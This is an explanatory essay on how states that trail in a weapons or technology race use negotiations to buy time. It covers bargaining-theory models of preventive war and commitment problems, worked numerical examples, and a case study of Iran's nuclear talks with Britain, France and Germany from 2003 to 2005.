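# How trailing states use negotiations to buy time for their programmes

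## What it means to buy time by negotiating

A state buys time by negotiating when it enters talks, or drags them out, for the sake of the delay. States that are behind in a weapons or technology race have the most reason to do this, because they grow stronger as long as nobody interferes with their work. Western governments have accused Iran and North Korea of buying time for their nuclear programmes, and historians still debate whether Britain bought time at Munich in 1938. The accusation is hard to prove because a state that wants a delay does many of the same things as one that wants an agreement.

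In October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany flew to Tehran, where Iran promised to suspend uranium enrichment, a process that can yield fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later acknowledged in a speech that engineers in Isfahan had meanwhile continued to equip the plant that makes the uranium gas needed for enrichment. *Bazaar Diplomacy*, a technical report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treats the European talks as a delaying tactic with which Iran put off inspections, tried to prevent sanctions and divided Europe from the United States. It also describes Mohammad Khatami, Iran's president at the time, as more willing to negotiate than his successor, though domestic politics limited what he could offer. Both descriptions may be right, because a government can want a deal and still welcome the delay before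 it gets one.

Iran was the laggard here, or trailing state, meaning the side whose programme is behind and which would be stronger later than it is now. The leader is the side that is ahead, or that has the power to stop the laggard's programme now. The two sides need not be seeking the same capability. The United States had possessed nuclear weapons for almost sixty years by 2003, but Tehran's concern was that it could bomb Isfahan or press for sanctions. The programme is the organised work that would make the laggard stronger, including its factories, stocks of material and the people who know how to run them.

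### What talks can postpone

The greatest danger to a trailing state is a preventive attack, in which the leading state strikes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A government that bombs a country during negotiations usually suffers diplomatically, so talks offer some protection but do not guarantee safety.

Sanctions come more slowly and through committees, which gives diplomats more opportunities to delay them. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member state, but a nuclear case normally reaches it from the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. Ongoing negotiations give board members a reason to wait. According to *Bazaar Diplomacy*, Iranian diplomats offered the appearance of concessions shortly before important international meetings and resolutions.

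Delay is valuable to a trailing state that expects export controls, because it can stockpile the goods its programme needs before their sale is restricted. Whatever it has imported by the time talks collapse stays in the country. This applies to centrifuge parts and to the advanced AI chips whose sale to China the United States began restricting in 2022.

Talks can also narrow the gap by slowing the leader's build-up, without affecting the trailing state's programme. A legislature may hesitate to fund more of a weapon that it expects a treaty to cap.

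A single negotiation can delay some threats to a state's programme and hasten others. For example, a trailing state that accepts inspections to avoid sanctions may show a potential attacker where its buildings are.

### Agreement and side effects

Fred Iklé, in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), drew on interviews with more than fifty diplomats and sorted the objectives of negotiation into five kinds. Four require an agreement: extending an arrangement that is about to lapse, normalising relations after a rupture, redistributing something from one side to the other, and creating a new arrangement. The fifth, which Iklé called side effects, covers results that come from the talking itself, whether or not anybody signs anything.

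*Diplomatic negotiation* (Meerts, 2014) summarises Iklé's point that a government can negotiate to gain time to prepare a war, or to keep the other side from going to war until war no longer looks attractive. Once a trailing state has dispersed its sites or built a weapon, an attack does the leading state more harm and achieves less.

Governments also negotiate to win approval. Iklé thought that they dread the reaction of parliaments, allies and the public if they refuse to talk, however remote the chance of agreement. He wrote that governments seeking such approval "value the act of negotiating as the Pharisee values prayer", in a passage that Eric Min quotes in *Words of War*. Leading states face this pressure too, which makes a trailing state's invitation awkward to decline. Margaret Thatcher recalled feeling "an almost intolerable pressure to negotiate for the sake of negotiation" during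 the Falklands War of 1982.

Side effects of negotiation, such as delay, are not evidence of bad faith. Even a government that badly wants a treaty gains time while its lawyers haggle over the text, and it may well welcome the extra time. Accusing a government of stalling is a claim about why it entered the talks, so Min calls talks "insincere" only when a party uses them primarily for their side effects.

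*False negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) explains why a state with no interest in a deal might still negotiate. In bargaining theory, each party compares an offer with its fallback, the best it can do without a deal. A "false negotiator" expects a coming change to make its fallback better than anything the other side would now offer, but it may lose that fallback if the talks stop. The paper's example is a company whose regulator is about to leave office. The successor will probably be easier to deal with, so the company wants no agreement yet, but if it walks out, the government may pass a harsher law or reach an agreement with a competitor.

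A trailing state's alternative to a deal is the position it will hold once its programme matures, but walking out of talks may provoke an attack or sanctions that would keep it from reaching that position. It therefore wants to avoid both a deal and a breakdown, and it may give up something valuable to prevent the breakdown. So a concession alone is rather weak evidence that a state wants an agreement.

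### Stalling, hedging and sincere talks that fail

A state is stalling when it negotiates to benefit from the delay and does not intend to accept any terms the other side could accept. Being willing to sign a treaty in which the opponent gives up everything does not rule out stalling, because almost any government would sign one.

A hedging state seeks an agreement but keeps its programme alive in case the talks fail or the agreement later breaks down. It may fear that the leader will cheat, or that an election will bring in a government that abandons the agreement. From outside, hedging looks the same as stalling, because in both cases the state negotiates while continuing its programme. Unlike a stalling state, however, a hedging state would accept a tolerable offer from the leader.

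In other talks, both sides want a settlement but fail to reach one. Min gives the example of the Russo-Polish War. In July 1919, about five months into the fighting, delegates from the two sides met on Soviet-held territory and discussed a border that would have favoured Poland. They reached no final agreement, but both wanted to meet again the following month, in secret, under cover of Red Cross prisoner exchanges. Min takes this as a sign that both sides were using the talks only to seek a compromise. In August 1920, the two governments sent diplomats to Minsk while their armies fought over Warsaw. This time each side wanted to see who would win the battle, so each made demands it expected the other to refuse, and the talks collapsed within a week.

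The two meetings show that a party's sincerity can change from one round of talks to the next. Glozman and colleagues also allow for this, since negotiators may start out wanting a deal and find that delay serves them better, or may be stalling when an unexpectedly good offer arrives. In long-running conflicts, according to Schwartz and Gilboa's *False Readiness*, parties may come to the table without having decided to make peace. Writers on conflict resolution have often assumed that parties who negotiate have already made that decision.

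Good faith requires a state to be ready both to accept some feasible agreement and to keep it after signing. A state can be ready to accept an agreement but not to keep it, for instance if it means to honour the terms only until it is strong enough to ignore them. Such a state is not stalling, since it would sign, but the agreement will not protect the leading state for long.

### Three tests

Whether a trailing state bought time by negotiating depends on what it intended, what happened to its programme during the talks, and how far the programme would have got without them.

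A negotiator's intentions are difficult to infer from behaviour at the table. Glozman and colleagues tested this with 38 students, working in pairs in which one played a high-tech company and the other a government agency. The pairs negotiated by instant message in three twenty-minute sessions over a week. Some of the company players were rewarded for reaching no agreement, provided the talks did not break off. Without being told which tactics to use, these players obstructed the negotiation and hid this by pretending to cooperate. The researchers knew which players were stalling because they had set the payoffs, but a foreign ministry has no comparable information about the other side.

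Historians can sometimes use instructions to delegates, minutes and memoirs as evidence of intent, but these sources can mislead. A negotiator whose rivals at home accuse him of giving too much away has reason to claim afterwards that he was only playing for time. A government also does not always have a single intention. *Bazaar Diplomacy* attributes the unpredictable and at times contradictory Iranian positions of 2009 to 2012 partly to turf wars inside the regime.

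What the programme did is easier to establish, because inspectors, satellites and trade records leave evidence of it. The measure depends on the technology.

- **Enrichment** raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of it, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically needs about 90. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders filled with uranium gas, can do all of this, so a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material.
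- **Reprocessing** is the plutonium route. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a chemical plant can then separate it from the used fuel.
- **Breakout time** is how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb if it dropped all limits. It shortens as the state adds centrifuges or accumulates enriched uranium. It covers the material only: the state would still have to build a working weapon and a means of delivering it.
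- **Compute** means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the part of an AI programme that outsiders can most easily count or withhold, but AI has no agreed equivalent of "enough for one bomb", and so no breakout time in the nuclear sense.

A trailing state that doubles its centrifuges while its diplomats talk is not necessarily stalling. A hedging state would build them too, and so might a state that wanted more to trade away in the final bargain. A state can also stall while its programme stands still, if it is waiting for something else. Musgrave, writing in his newsletter *Systematic Hatreds* about the American-Iranian talks of 2026, argues that Tehran has reason to hold out until after the American midterm elections, when a weakened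 president might concede more. On that account, delay is useful to Iran even if its centrifuges sit idle, although it also prolongs the damage to an economy already in poor shape.

The hardest question is how far the programme would have got without talks, since it concerns events that did not happen. The Falklands War shows the difficulty, although Britain was not a laggard in the sense used here. Argentina seized the islands on 2 April 1982, an American mediator was at work within three days, and a second round of talks followed in May. *Words of War* classes both rounds as insincere and notes that Britain used the period to send its forces south. But the ships needed those weeks to cross the Atlantic with or without talks. The talks bought Britain time only if Argentina would otherwise have used April and May differently, for example by reinforcing the islands more heavily.

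Judging whether talks bought time for a weapons programme takes two guesses, one about what the leader would have done without them and another about how much that would have set the programme back. Depending on these guesses, the same progress during talks can count as a gain or a loss. In an invented example, a laggard negotiates for eighteen months and freezes half of its work as a condition of the talks, so it completes nine months' worth of progress. If the leader would otherwise have imposed sanctions after six months and cut the pace of work by a third, the laggard would have completed fourteen months' worth, six at full speed and eight under sanctions, so the talks set it back five months. If the leader would instead have bombed the sites after six months, destroying what the laggard had built in that time and halting work for the remaining twelve, the laggard would have completed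 nothing, so the talks gained it nine months.

The leading state's war plans, its draft sanctions resolutions and the number of votes behind those resolutions can narrow the guesses about what the trailing state was escaping by negotiating. Much of this evidence stays secret for decades, and even a complete archive would not show how well an attack or sanctions would have worked.

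## Why delay favours the side that is catching up

A leading state that could destroy a rival's programme has to weigh what an attack would bring now against what it could still hold once the programme is complete. Political scientists have used models of bargaining between states to show when the trailing state gains by keeping the leading state negotiating, and how much trust the leading state needs before negotiating makes sense.

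The explanation starts from a puzzle that James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the division they expect a war to produce. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, the stronger would win a war with probability 0.8, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. The stronger state can expect 0.7 from a war and the weaker one 0.1, so any split that gives the stronger state between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement that both prefer to war.

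### A promise the laggard cannot make

The difficulty over trust is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself not to use that strength. The laggard would gladly promise restraint to avoid a war while it is weak, and the leader would gladly accept to avoid the expense of war. But no court can enforce the promise, and both sides know that the laggard will have reason to ask for more once it is stronger. The leader may therefore choose a preventive attack.

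In Fearon's account, the leading state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. He points out that if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on imported oil. War can start this way even between governments that bear each other no malice and understand each other's aims perfectly.

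Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon thinks the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not claim that fear of a stronger Russia caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made them much more willing to risk war.

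### A worked example

A hypothetical two-period example shows the size of the problem. The prize is worth 1 in each period, and whoever wins a war keeps it from then on. The leader would win with probability 0.8 now but only 0.4 in the second period, when the trailing state's programme is complete. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens. As in Fearon's model, the trailing state proposes terms, and the leader accepts them or fights.

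If the leader attacks now, it can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5.

The value of peace to the leader depends on what the laggard will offer later. In the second period, war would be worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the leader, so it would accept 0.3, and the laggard would have no reason to offer more. In the first period, the laggard can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. The best peace it can offer is therefore worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to the leader. Attacking in the first period is worth more than that, and the laggard would have no reason to keep a promise to offer more later, so the leader attacks.

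War leaves both sides worse off than a binding treaty would. The laggard's expected payoff from war is 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. A binding treaty that gave the leader 0.8 and the laggard 0.2 in each period would have brought them 1.6 and 0.4. The treaty fails because the leader knows that the laggard could take 0.7 instead of 0.2 in the second period.

With the same numbers, a laggard that surrendered the entire prize in the first period to avoid war would still collect 0.7 in the second, more than twice what it could expect from a war. A laggard under threat should therefore be willing to make large concessions in exchange for delay, and the leader can infer little from a generous opening offer about what will happen later.

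The leader would be content to wait if its later chance of winning were at least 0.6, because 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. A laggard can therefore avoid an attack by giving up part of its future strength. Fearon notes that rising states can have an incentive to do this, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation" in the same way. A state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. The sacrifice has to be hard to reverse, because otherwise it is no more reliable than a promise.

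The leader also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept 0.3, the laggard would have to offer more. The laggard would expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war at that point, so it would concede up to 0.5 to avoid one. The leader's total could then reach 1.5, as much as an attack brings. But once in the second period, the leader would do better to accept an offer of, say, 0.4 than to fight for an expected 0.3, so the laggard has no reason to believe the threat.

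### How large and how fast

Fearon's own model runs for an unlimited number of periods. Write p₁ and p₂ for the laggard's chance of winning now and later, c for the leader's cost of war, and δ for the weight that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one, a number between 0 and 1. The leader attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In the example, the laggard's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With δ at 0.9, the left side is 0.34. If a war did the leader damage equal to one period's whole prize, the right side would still be only 0.01. The leader suffers the damage of a war once but suffers the decline in every later period, so the prospect of that damage does little to restrain it.

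In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell extends this result and his own 1999 model of preventive war. He shows that the same condition explains why bargaining breaks down in coups, prolonged civil wars and preventive wars between states. Bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus the total that the two sides could secure by fighting. In his version, the declining state makes the offers, which helps it, and fighting destroys a fixed share of the prize. If the states are very patient, a jump of 0.4 in the laggard's probability of winning leads to war unless fighting would destroy more than about 29 per cent of the prize.

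Powell's condition concerns shifts that are both large and rapid. A laggard whose strength grows gradually has more opportunities to compensate the leader along the way. But *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that models the shift over any number of periods, derives a condition under which relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war. A leader that looks decades ahead cares about the final balance of power as well as the speed of the shift.

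Diplomats in a weapons dispute often bargain over a source of military strength, such as whether the trailing state may keep a particular plant. Each concession then weakens the leading state's position in the next round. Powell describes an unpublished 1996 result of Fearon's showing that the leading state still concedes rather than fights, as long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The trailing state makes a series of gains, each small enough that conceding is no worse for the leading state than fighting. War comes when a single concession would shift the odds sharply, as the loss of a strategic mountain pass might. A trailing state therefore has reason to advance in small steps for as long as it can.

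In a nuclear programme, the obvious jump in a state's power comes when it has a working bomb. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### Talking to a laggard that may be honest

The argument so far assumes the leader knows that the laggard will use its new strength. In practice, the leader has to guess. Suppose the leader now holds 0.8 of the prize and talks would preserve this division for the first period. A laggard negotiating in good faith would also leave the leader 0.8 in the second period, for a total of 1.6. A stalling laggard would finish its programme and then leave the leader 0.3, for a total of 1.1. Attacking would still give the leader 1.5.

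If h is the probability that the laggard is honest, talks are worth 1.1 + 0.5h to the leader. An attack is worth 1.5, so talks are the better choice only when h is above 0.8. The threshold is this high because talks with an honest laggard leave the leader only 0.1 better off than an attack would, while talks with a stalling one leave it 0.4 worse off.

| Case | Attack now | Talks with an honest laggard | Talks with a stalling laggard | Chance of honesty needed |
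|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | above 0.80 |
| Partial freeze keeps the leader's later chance at 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.35 | above 0.60 |
| War costs the leader 0.3 in either period | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | above about 0.57 |

A partial freeze limits the damage if the laggard turns out to be stalling. The leader could still expect 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 in the second period, so it needs less confidence in the laggard's intentions. Since 0.65 is also above the break-even value of 0.6, the leader would not need to trust the laggard at all if the laggard handed over at least 0.95 of the prize in the first period.

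If war would do the leader more harm, the leader will negotiate with a laggard it trusts less than it would otherwise need to. The added harm lowers the value of attacking and the value of being deceived by 0.2 each, but does not change the value of an honest agreement. The leader is no safer, though. If it knew that the laggard was stalling, it would still prefer an attack, worth 1.3, to the best peace on offer, now worth 1.1.

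The laggard cannot raise h just by declaring itself honest, because a stalling government would make the same declaration. Fearon proves a related result for a simple game in which one state makes a single demand and the other accepts or fights. Letting the second state first announce how costly it would find a war changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

It is hard to give convincing evidence without helping the other side. Before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew its own army better than any European government did. Fearon argues that Japan had no practical way to turn this knowledge into concessions. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A trailing state with hidden or vulnerable sites has the same problem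 when it wants to prove restraint.

Each extra month of talks also carries some risk for the trailing state, because the leading state may learn something its rival would rather hide. Many models assume that better information leads to a settlement, but Powell thinks this gives a strange reading of 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an opponent whose demands it was unwilling to meet, and this brought war nearer.

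### Holding out when an agreement will last

Talks can be slow even when neither side is using the delay to arm. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998), two states want to cooperate but prefer different versions of the agreement. Each holds out, hoping the other will give way, although the delay hurts both. Once they agree, each is tempted to cheat and has to be deterred by the prospect that cooperation will end.

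Political scientists had generally expected states that care about the future to cooperate more easily, because the threat of losing that cooperation matters more to them. Fearon agrees that caring about the future helps states keep agreements, but finds that it makes agreements harder to reach. The longer an agreement will last, the more a state gains from better terms, and the longer it makes sense to hold out for them. In one of his examples, both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year and take a year on average to agree. If they discounted it by 5 per cent, his formula would put the average wait at two years. A government that takes a treaty seriously may therefore argue over it for longer than one that expects it to collapse.

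In Fearon's model, both states lose by waiting. When neither knows how much the other loses, the one that suffers less from having no agreement holds out longer and usually gets the terms it prefers. A laggard whose programme keeps running during the talks may gain by waiting, which makes it hard to outlast. A leader facing such a laggard may end up making concessions for a settlement that the laggard was willing to accept all along.

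When neither side expects an agreement to hold, neither has an incentive to bargain seriously. Each can hold out forever, or sign at any time without intending to comply. Fearon infers that states that bargain hard over terms probably think they can solve the problem of enforcement. But hard bargaining is only suggestive evidence of sincerity, since a stalling delegation can haggle over details too.

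Fearon's result assumes that the two sides can choose between only two agreements. Most disputes allow compromises in between, and in many models where both sides know each other's interests and can offer any split, they agree at once. Fearon concedes that when interests are hidden, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether a longer future means more delay.

### Programmes the leader may not see

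In the models so far, the laggard's strength grows by itself, as an economy might. Weapons programmes are different because a government decides to build them. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments. They find that if the leader can see the decision perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the laggard from investing, and peace prevails. In the worked example, a laggard that started its programme in full view would provoke a war worth 0.3 to it, whereas it could have had 0.4 by accepting the existing division.

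Secrecy undoes this. A laggard that expects to escape notice may try to present the leader with a finished weapon, and a leader that fears this may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme. The table's calculation also applies here, with the chance of a secret programme replacing the chance of dishonesty. If a secret programme would leave the leader with 1.1 and the absence of one with 1.6, the leader does better to attack once it puts the chance of a programme above 0.2. If it attacks when the chance is only just above 0.2, and has judged the odds correctly, it will attack a state with no programme nearly four times in five.

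Talks that produce no new information give a trailing state's hidden programme time to mature. If the state is not building anything, talks that bring in inspectors can remove the suspicion that would otherwise lead to an attack on it.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a leading state that has to judge a rival programme's progress over time from imperfect information. Without an agreement, the leading state watches the programme and attacks only when a weapon seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the leading state finds out. Bas and Coe show that this can produce surprise weapons, crises over suspected progress and "mistaken" preventive wars, even though both governments act rationally.

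Extending the worked example shows why waiting can make sense. Suppose the leader can strike just before the programme is complete, while the leader's chance of winning is still 0.8. It would collect 0.8 in the first period and expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from the war, or 1.5 in total, the same as from attacking at once. If the programme fails by itself and the division stays as it was, the leader gets 1.6 and avoids a war. If the laggard finishes in secret, the leader gets 1.1. Waiting is therefore better when the programme is more than four times as likely to fail as to be finished in secret. A laggard can gain from this patience without ever opening a negotiation, which is another reason to be careful about attributing the time it had to talks.

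In Bas and Coe's model, the danger to the laggard ends as soon as it has nuclear weapons, because the leader then offers terms it will accept and no war follows. The last stretch before completion is therefore the most dangerous for the laggard, and also when further delay helps it most.

According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017), which summarises the work of Bas and Coe, measures such as better intelligence or a stronger capacity to attack can deter some states from seeking nuclear weapons and encourage others, so a leader has to judge each policy by its effect on each potential proliferator.

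### Early deals and late deals

In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that a laggard and a leader can agree to end the laggard's programme in return for concessions only if they would otherwise face a costly conflict. A leader that would tolerate the programme anyway has no reason to offer concessions, and the laggard has no reason to stop if the leader threatens nothing.

Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the leader believes the programme is close to success. Early on, the leader can credibly threaten only sanctions for cheating, but near the end it can threaten an immediate attack, which enforces the deal better. The laggard has more to give up by then, however, so the leader has to offer it more.

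This creates an incentive to wait. A laggard that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and carry on with its programme. It may want an agreement throughout and still refuse one for years, which looks a lot like stalling. The same reasoning may explain why some early deals do not last. If the laggard comes to expect better terms when its programme is nearly complete, and only sanctions stand in its way, it has reason to resume work.

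A trailing state may also have built its programme partly to trade it away. Research for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), a think tank, describes states that use their ability to develop a bomb as leverage. They threaten to build one and promise to give it up in return for concessions. Other states are determined to get a bomb and negotiate only because outside pressure or technical trouble has forced them to. Carnegie regards their diplomacy as a tactic that serves the programme.

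Good Authority's *Bargaining theory and the Iran deal* (2013) applies the commitment problem to the Iran talks of the time. As long as Iran kept enrichment plants, it could restart the work whenever it chose, so the negotiators were in effect bargaining over how much time would pass between a decision to break the agreement and a finished weapon. The United States could accept a deal if it would have enough time to detect the breach and act. Like the partial freeze in the example, such an agreement keeps the later balance of power from moving too far against the leader, whatever the laggard intends.

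### Where the arithmetic misleads

The worked example gives the leader only war or peace. Real leaders can also impose sanctions, sabotage equipment, arm their allies or speed up their own programmes, and they should compare talks with the best of these options. Attack may not be a serious option. If a war in either period would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.8, attacking now would bring it 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. Talks with a stalling laggard would also bring it 0.8, all in the first period, because the laggard could leave it nothing in the second without provoking a war. Such a leader loses nothing by talking, even if it is sure the laggard is stalling. The laggard does not need the talks to prevent an attack, though they may still hold off sanctions.

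Powell points out that a state may also prefer to fight if the forces needed to deter its opponent year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. This motive does not depend on any shift in power, so a leader could still attack a trailing state that had completely frozen its programme, to avoid the continuing cost of containing it.

The example also assumes the laggard's growth is certain. If its programme has an even chance of failing, and failure leaves the leader with its 0.8, the expected value of talks with a stalling laggard rises from 1.1 to 1.35. Talks are then worthwhile for the leader if the chance that the laggard is honest is above 0.6, instead of 0.8, which is the same improvement as the partial freeze gave. A laggard that is falling further behind has no reason to delay and should settle early, while it still has something to trade.

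In the standard models, a state that is growing stronger should keep the peace and let its power increase. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war anyway. Monteiro and Debs ask why such a state would expect its position to worsen. One possible reason, which the worked example leaves out, is that the leading state can hold back its rival's growth, for instance by cutting off materials the rival has to import. The trailing state may then be running out of time even though its programme has been advancing.

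Finally, the models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon acknowledges that governments often have to build agreement among ministries and interest groups before making a new offer, so a delegation may hold the same position for months without intending to delay. Powell adds that domestic factions face commitment problems among themselves, which can lead to a war that two unified states would have avoided.

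Domestic politics also changes the meaning of h. A government may sign an agreement sincerely but lose office before the programme could be finished. As Good Authority observed of Iran, even sincere leaders cannot promise what their successors will do. The leading state therefore has to estimate the chance that whoever governs in the later period will keep to the agreement, and the character of the current negotiators is only part of the evidence for that.

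## Suspending only what was not ready: Iran and the Europeans, 2003 to 2005

Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany (the EU-3) from October 2003 until August 2005. During the talks it agreed to three suspensions of nuclear work, each wider than the last. Critics say Iran stopped only what it could already do and used the time to finish the rest. Inspectors recorded progress at the Isfahan conversion plant, but also found the centrifuges at Natanz idle. The United States did not take part in the talks and wanted the Security Council to take up the case.

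### The threat of referral

In August 2002, news media reported that Iran was building an underground nuclear plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. An exiled opposition group had revealed the sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), asked to see them, but a visit planned for October did not take place until February 2003. An IAEA report reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2005) records that Iran then declared two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time. The smaller, a pilot plant, was nearly finished, and the commercial-scale plant was under construction.

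According to MEED's *Off the hook ...for now*, a September 2003 resolution by the IAEA's Board of Governors gave Iran until 31 October to disclose all its nuclear activities, sign a protocol allowing snap inspections and suspend enrichment. If Iran refused, the Board could send the case to the Security Council.

In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, the published text of his speech, Rouhani (2005) describes the dilemma Iranian officials faced. A complete account of past nuclear work could justify referring Iran to the Security Council, because it would reveal activities Iran had never reported, but an incomplete account would violate the resolution. The officials concluded that the Board would refer Iran in November even if it cooperated fully. Rouhani said they did not expect to avoid referral for ever, but wanted to avoid it while Iran was unprepared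 and the United States was at the height of its confidence after invading Iraq.

Iranian officials disagreed about whether Europe could help, since some thought the Europeans would never stand up to Washington. Iran's leaders nevertheless put Rouhani in charge of the case and invited the three foreign ministers. On 21 October he and the ministers agreed on the Tehran Declaration. Iran promised to cooperate fully with the inspectors, to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives them wider access, and to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing activities "as defined by the IAEA".

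According to Rouhani, the Europeans promised in return to resist American pressure for a referral. They kept this promise at the Board's November meeting, although Australia, Japan and South Korea supported the United States. Rouhani thought the Europeans wanted a delay themselves because they feared another crisis in the region so soon after Iraq.

Rouhani also said that Iran's leaders had decided to take the promised steps even without a deal. If so, Iran received European protection in exchange for steps it would have taken anyway. But the claim also suited a negotiator under attack at home, where people had argued publicly over whether accepting the protocol was treason.

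### What Iran stopped, and when

The Tehran Declaration left the meaning of "enrichment activities" to be settled later. A suspension could mean only switching off the centrifuges, or it could also cover building more of them and making uranium hexafluoride, the gas they enrich. A conversion plant such as Isfahan makes this gas from yellowcake, a powder milled from uranium ore.

Iran's suspension was narrow at first. In November 2003 it shut down a cascade, or linked group, of 164 centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant. It did not specify the scope of its suspension to the IAEA until 29 December. In January, Sully (2004) reported from Vienna that the IAEA and Iran were still negotiating a definition of suspension. Inspectors had found that Iran had stopped installing centrifuges at Natanz but was still assembling them and honouring contracts. The Arms Control Association, an American research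 and advocacy group, reported that assembly continued until mid-January and the manufacture of parts until February.

In an understanding reached in Brussels in February 2004, Iran promised to extend its suspension to the manufacture, assembly and testing of centrifuges (Pullinger, *Iran*, 2004). Suppliers could still make some parts under existing contracts, but the parts would be stored under IAEA seal. The suspension still did not cover Isfahan.

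In March Iran told the IAEA that it had given the necessary instructions, but that checks could begin only on 10 April because of the approaching Iranian New Year holidays (IAEA 2004).

According to MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, the Europeans for their part pledged in Brussels to have Iran's file closed at the Board's June meeting and to supply Iran with advanced nuclear technology. The Board instead criticised Iran for failing to cooperate fully. Iran Watch's *Rowhani Discusses Iran's Nuclear Program* quotes Rouhani accusing the Europeans of breaking their word. Iran resumed making parts and assembling centrifuges about ten weeks after the checks had been due to begin.

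MEMRI goes further and says Iran resumed enriching uranium, but the inspectors' evidence contradicts this. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2004) states that the cascade had not operated between its shutdown and the latest inspection on 11 October 2004.

In September 2004 the IAEA's Board complained that Iran's suspensions fell "significantly short" of what the agency had understood them to cover. It asked Iran to stop all enrichment-related work, and this time it named tests and production at Isfahan.

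The Paris Agreement, which took effect on 15 November 2004, closed most of the gaps. Iran agreed to stop making, importing, assembling, installing, testing and operating centrifuges. It also agreed to stop all work on separating plutonium and all tests and production at conversion plants. Iran then annoyed the Europeans by asking to keep using about twenty centrifuge components for research, but on 29 November the IAEA's director general reported that it was implementing the suspension in full.

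| Activity | Tehran Declaration, October 2003 | Brussels understanding, February 2004 | Paris Agreement, November 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running centrifuges at Natanz | Stopped in November | Stopped | Stopped |
| Installing centrifuges at Natanz | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Assembling centrifuges | Continued until mid-January 2004 | Stopped, then resumed after June | Stopped |
| Making centrifuge parts | Continued until February 2004 | Stopped except under some existing contracts, then resumed after June | Stopped |
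| Converting uranium at Isfahan | Not covered; construction continued | Not covered; test production began | Stopped until August 2005 |
| Reprocessing | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Heavy-water reactor at Arak | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The Board had asked Iran separately to reconsider building the reactor, a potential source of plutonium.

### Two ideas of a guarantee

The Paris suspension was meant to last while the two sides negotiated a long-term arrangement. That arrangement had to include "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, but the Paris agreement did not define what would count as one.

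Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, had already set out Britain's position in January 2005, in his preface to the Foreign Office collection. He acknowledged that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not specifically prohibit enrichment for peaceful purposes, but he thought Iran's record of undeclared work required it to give up making its own fuel for the time being and buy fuel abroad, as most countries with reactors did.

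Iran had been equally clear that the suspension was temporary. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who, within a week of the Paris Agreement taking effect, called a permanent suspension "not negotiable". Rouhani told reporters at the end of November that the suspension would last only as long as the talks, which should take months, not years. But Hossein Mousavian, who led Iran's delegation to the IAEA, had said in October that Iran would negotiate a "mechanism" to show that its programme was peaceful. He also conceded that a suspension alone would not remove the suspicion that Iran might later make weapons.

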